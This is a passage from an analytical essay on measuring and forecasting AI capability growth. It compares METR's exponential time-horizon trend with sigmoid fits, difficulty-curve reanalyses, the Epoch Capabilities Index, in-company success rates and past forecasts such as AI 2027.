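Opus 4.5 was also above the ceiling, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks, so a change of tasks does not explain its result. Ge and colleagues did not include it in their fit, and the newest model they did include came out a few days earlier. The result counts against the single sigmoid, but not decisively, because the confidence interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

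The sigmoid had looked like an excellent fit, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, which gives recent models much more weight. A 10% error on a 173-minute horizon adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while a 100% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts about the same for every model. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid therefore mainly describes the period since late 2024, when horizons rose in nearly a straight line.

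METR rejects a logistic trend because it sees no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling, as they can with reinforcement learning curves. Ge and colleagues would accept much of this. They write that they are trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Why multiplied sigmoids can look exponential

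Ge and colleagues' theorem about multiplied sigmoids survives the failure of the single one. For k technologies with midpoints s units of time apart, the product is

f(x) = σ(x − s) · σ(x − 2s) · … · σ(x − ks), with σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)

They prove three results for any spacing s of at least 2. Up to time 0, before any technology reaches its midpoint, f grows like e^(kx), to within a constant factor. Between the first midpoint and the last, it follows roughly

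f(x) ≈ exp(−(s/2)(k − x/s)²)

After the last midpoint, it stays between 1/4 and 1.

The growth rate of f depends on how many technologies are still growing. A sigmoid grows exponentially far below its midpoint and is nearly constant far above it. With three technologies, f first grows like e^(3x). Its growth rate then falls to about 2 after the first midpoint, to 1 after the second, and to zero after the third. Over a short period the curve can easily look exponential, but on a logarithmic scale it keeps bending downwards.

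METR's doubling time is shorter for recent models, so growth has sped up. The theorem rules out such a speed-up because all the technologies are present from the beginning and can only drop out. Ge and colleagues' fitted formula allows it because reasoning starts to contribute only with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They put the midpoint for the basic model in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026.

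The result for Opus 4.6 doesn't test this formula against METR's exponential, because the two forecasts hardly differ before July 2026. Continued exponential growth in METR's November update is evidence against the formula. But a few months of new models are a weak test, because under the formula, growth begins to slow only at a midpoint.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, so that difficulty could rise quickly over some task lengths and slowly over others. They tested it by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the omitted results. Both versions of their method did better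 than a formula like METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the differences were uncertain for most individual models.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task takes people fifteen times as long as a 2-minute one, but it is not much harder for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. The two increases look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

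The horizons of the leading models passed through this range between GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), so that part of the trend may exaggerate how much the models improved. For the strongest models, the new method gives almost the same success curves as the old one, so it does not change the starting point of the forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

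They warn that nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks much longer than a day. If the curve has another flat stretch there, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in the models. If it has a steep stretch, horizons could seem to plateau while the models kept improving at the same rate.

The human times may be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

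An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but it does change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move that date earlier or later by about 106 days on the faster trend and 236 days on the slower one. The slope would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to faster people, because the longest tasks would then look too short and METR would underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

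### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a is 0.2, a model 5 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, one 10 points above scores 88%, and one 20 points above scores 98%. Each benchmark is informative only about models near its difficulty. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one link the two, so the index can keep rising after a benchmark saturates.

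Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, puts the pace since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Naam describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, and at 16.4 points every 111 days. METR finds that its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so one can also apply these rates to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The slower rate gives 37 hours for November 2026, and the faster rate gives 52 hours.

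The index therefore supports the middle forecast in the table more than either extreme. It is not fully independent evidence, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own measurements. The rule may also fail for models beyond the range of those measurements.

### Scales without natural units

Progress on the index looks linear, while METR's horizons rise exponentially. If a five-point gain on the index always corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, both charts show the same progress in different units, and there is no strong reason to treat either unit as the natural one.

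Measuring progress by the minutes added to the time horizon leads to odd conclusions. With the corrected figures, the horizon rose by 426 minutes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, compared with 293 minutes in the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone would say that AI improved more between those two models than in all the time before.

Exponential growth in minutes could also reflect how human working time relates to difficulty. Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time people need. A model that gained one step in ability every four months would then double its horizon every four months, even though its ability was growing at a constant rate.

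The distances between models on the Epoch index depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A rise from 50% to 73% is, by definition, the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

The two measures also cannot fully confirm each other. Both show faster progress since 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models. But new benchmarks from that period also concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, as do METR's longer tasks. Tests that suit the newest models particularly well can make their lead look larger on both measures.

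Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's own improved horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be quite a good measure of general ability on its tasks, even where the horizons in minutes are misleading.

The lack of natural units is a serious problem for claims that progress as a whole is speeding up or slowing down. It matters less for a forecast in the measure's own terms, such as the date by which a model will complete half the 40-hour tasks in a given suite, because results can still show whether that forecast was right.

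### Success rates on real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear criteria for success, unlike most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed its researchers' own tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough fit of METR's formula to the two rows, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. The October figure is far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. The models in the two rows came from a different company, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

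Naam makes the same comparison at an 80% success rate. He finds that agents succeed at this rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons expected from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam accepts that part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. An expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.

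Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts, based on the 80% rate between June and October. The 50% horizons calculated from OpenAI's table imply a smaller slowdown, with a doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its long-run one. Two task lengths and two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

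### How published forecasts fared

METR's 2025 paper gave a long-run doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks. Doubling every seven months from there gives 2.4 hours in November 2025 and 3.1 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours in November, about twice the predicted horizon, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, about four times the predicted horizon.

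The paper had noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. A forecaster who assumed a doubling every four months on that basis would have predicted 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5, which is close, and 7.2 hours for Opus 4.6, which is still too low.

METR also predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, or by early 2030. Starting from Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in February 2027 on the faster trend and in July 2028 on the slower one. Both dates are well before 2030, although succeeding half the time on tidy test problems falls short of automating the work.

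*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in April 2025, missed in the opposite direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. On a scale like METR's, its fast scenario had AI completing tasks by late 2026 that take people months, and tasks by the end of 2027 that take them more than a year. Two months of work is over 300 hours. Naam's comparison implies an 80% horizon of roughly 9 hours for late 2026, and even the 50% horizons implied by the Epoch index are only 37 to 52 hours.

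Naam estimates that the scenario is off by a factor of more than 100, but he compares its forecast with real work inside AI companies. The forecasters had warned that horizons might be much shorter on such work than on benchmarks, and they have since revised their forecasts. The claim about the end of 2027 will be hard to test whichever comparison is used, because METR would need tasks that take a person more than a year and a way to confirm that they take that long.
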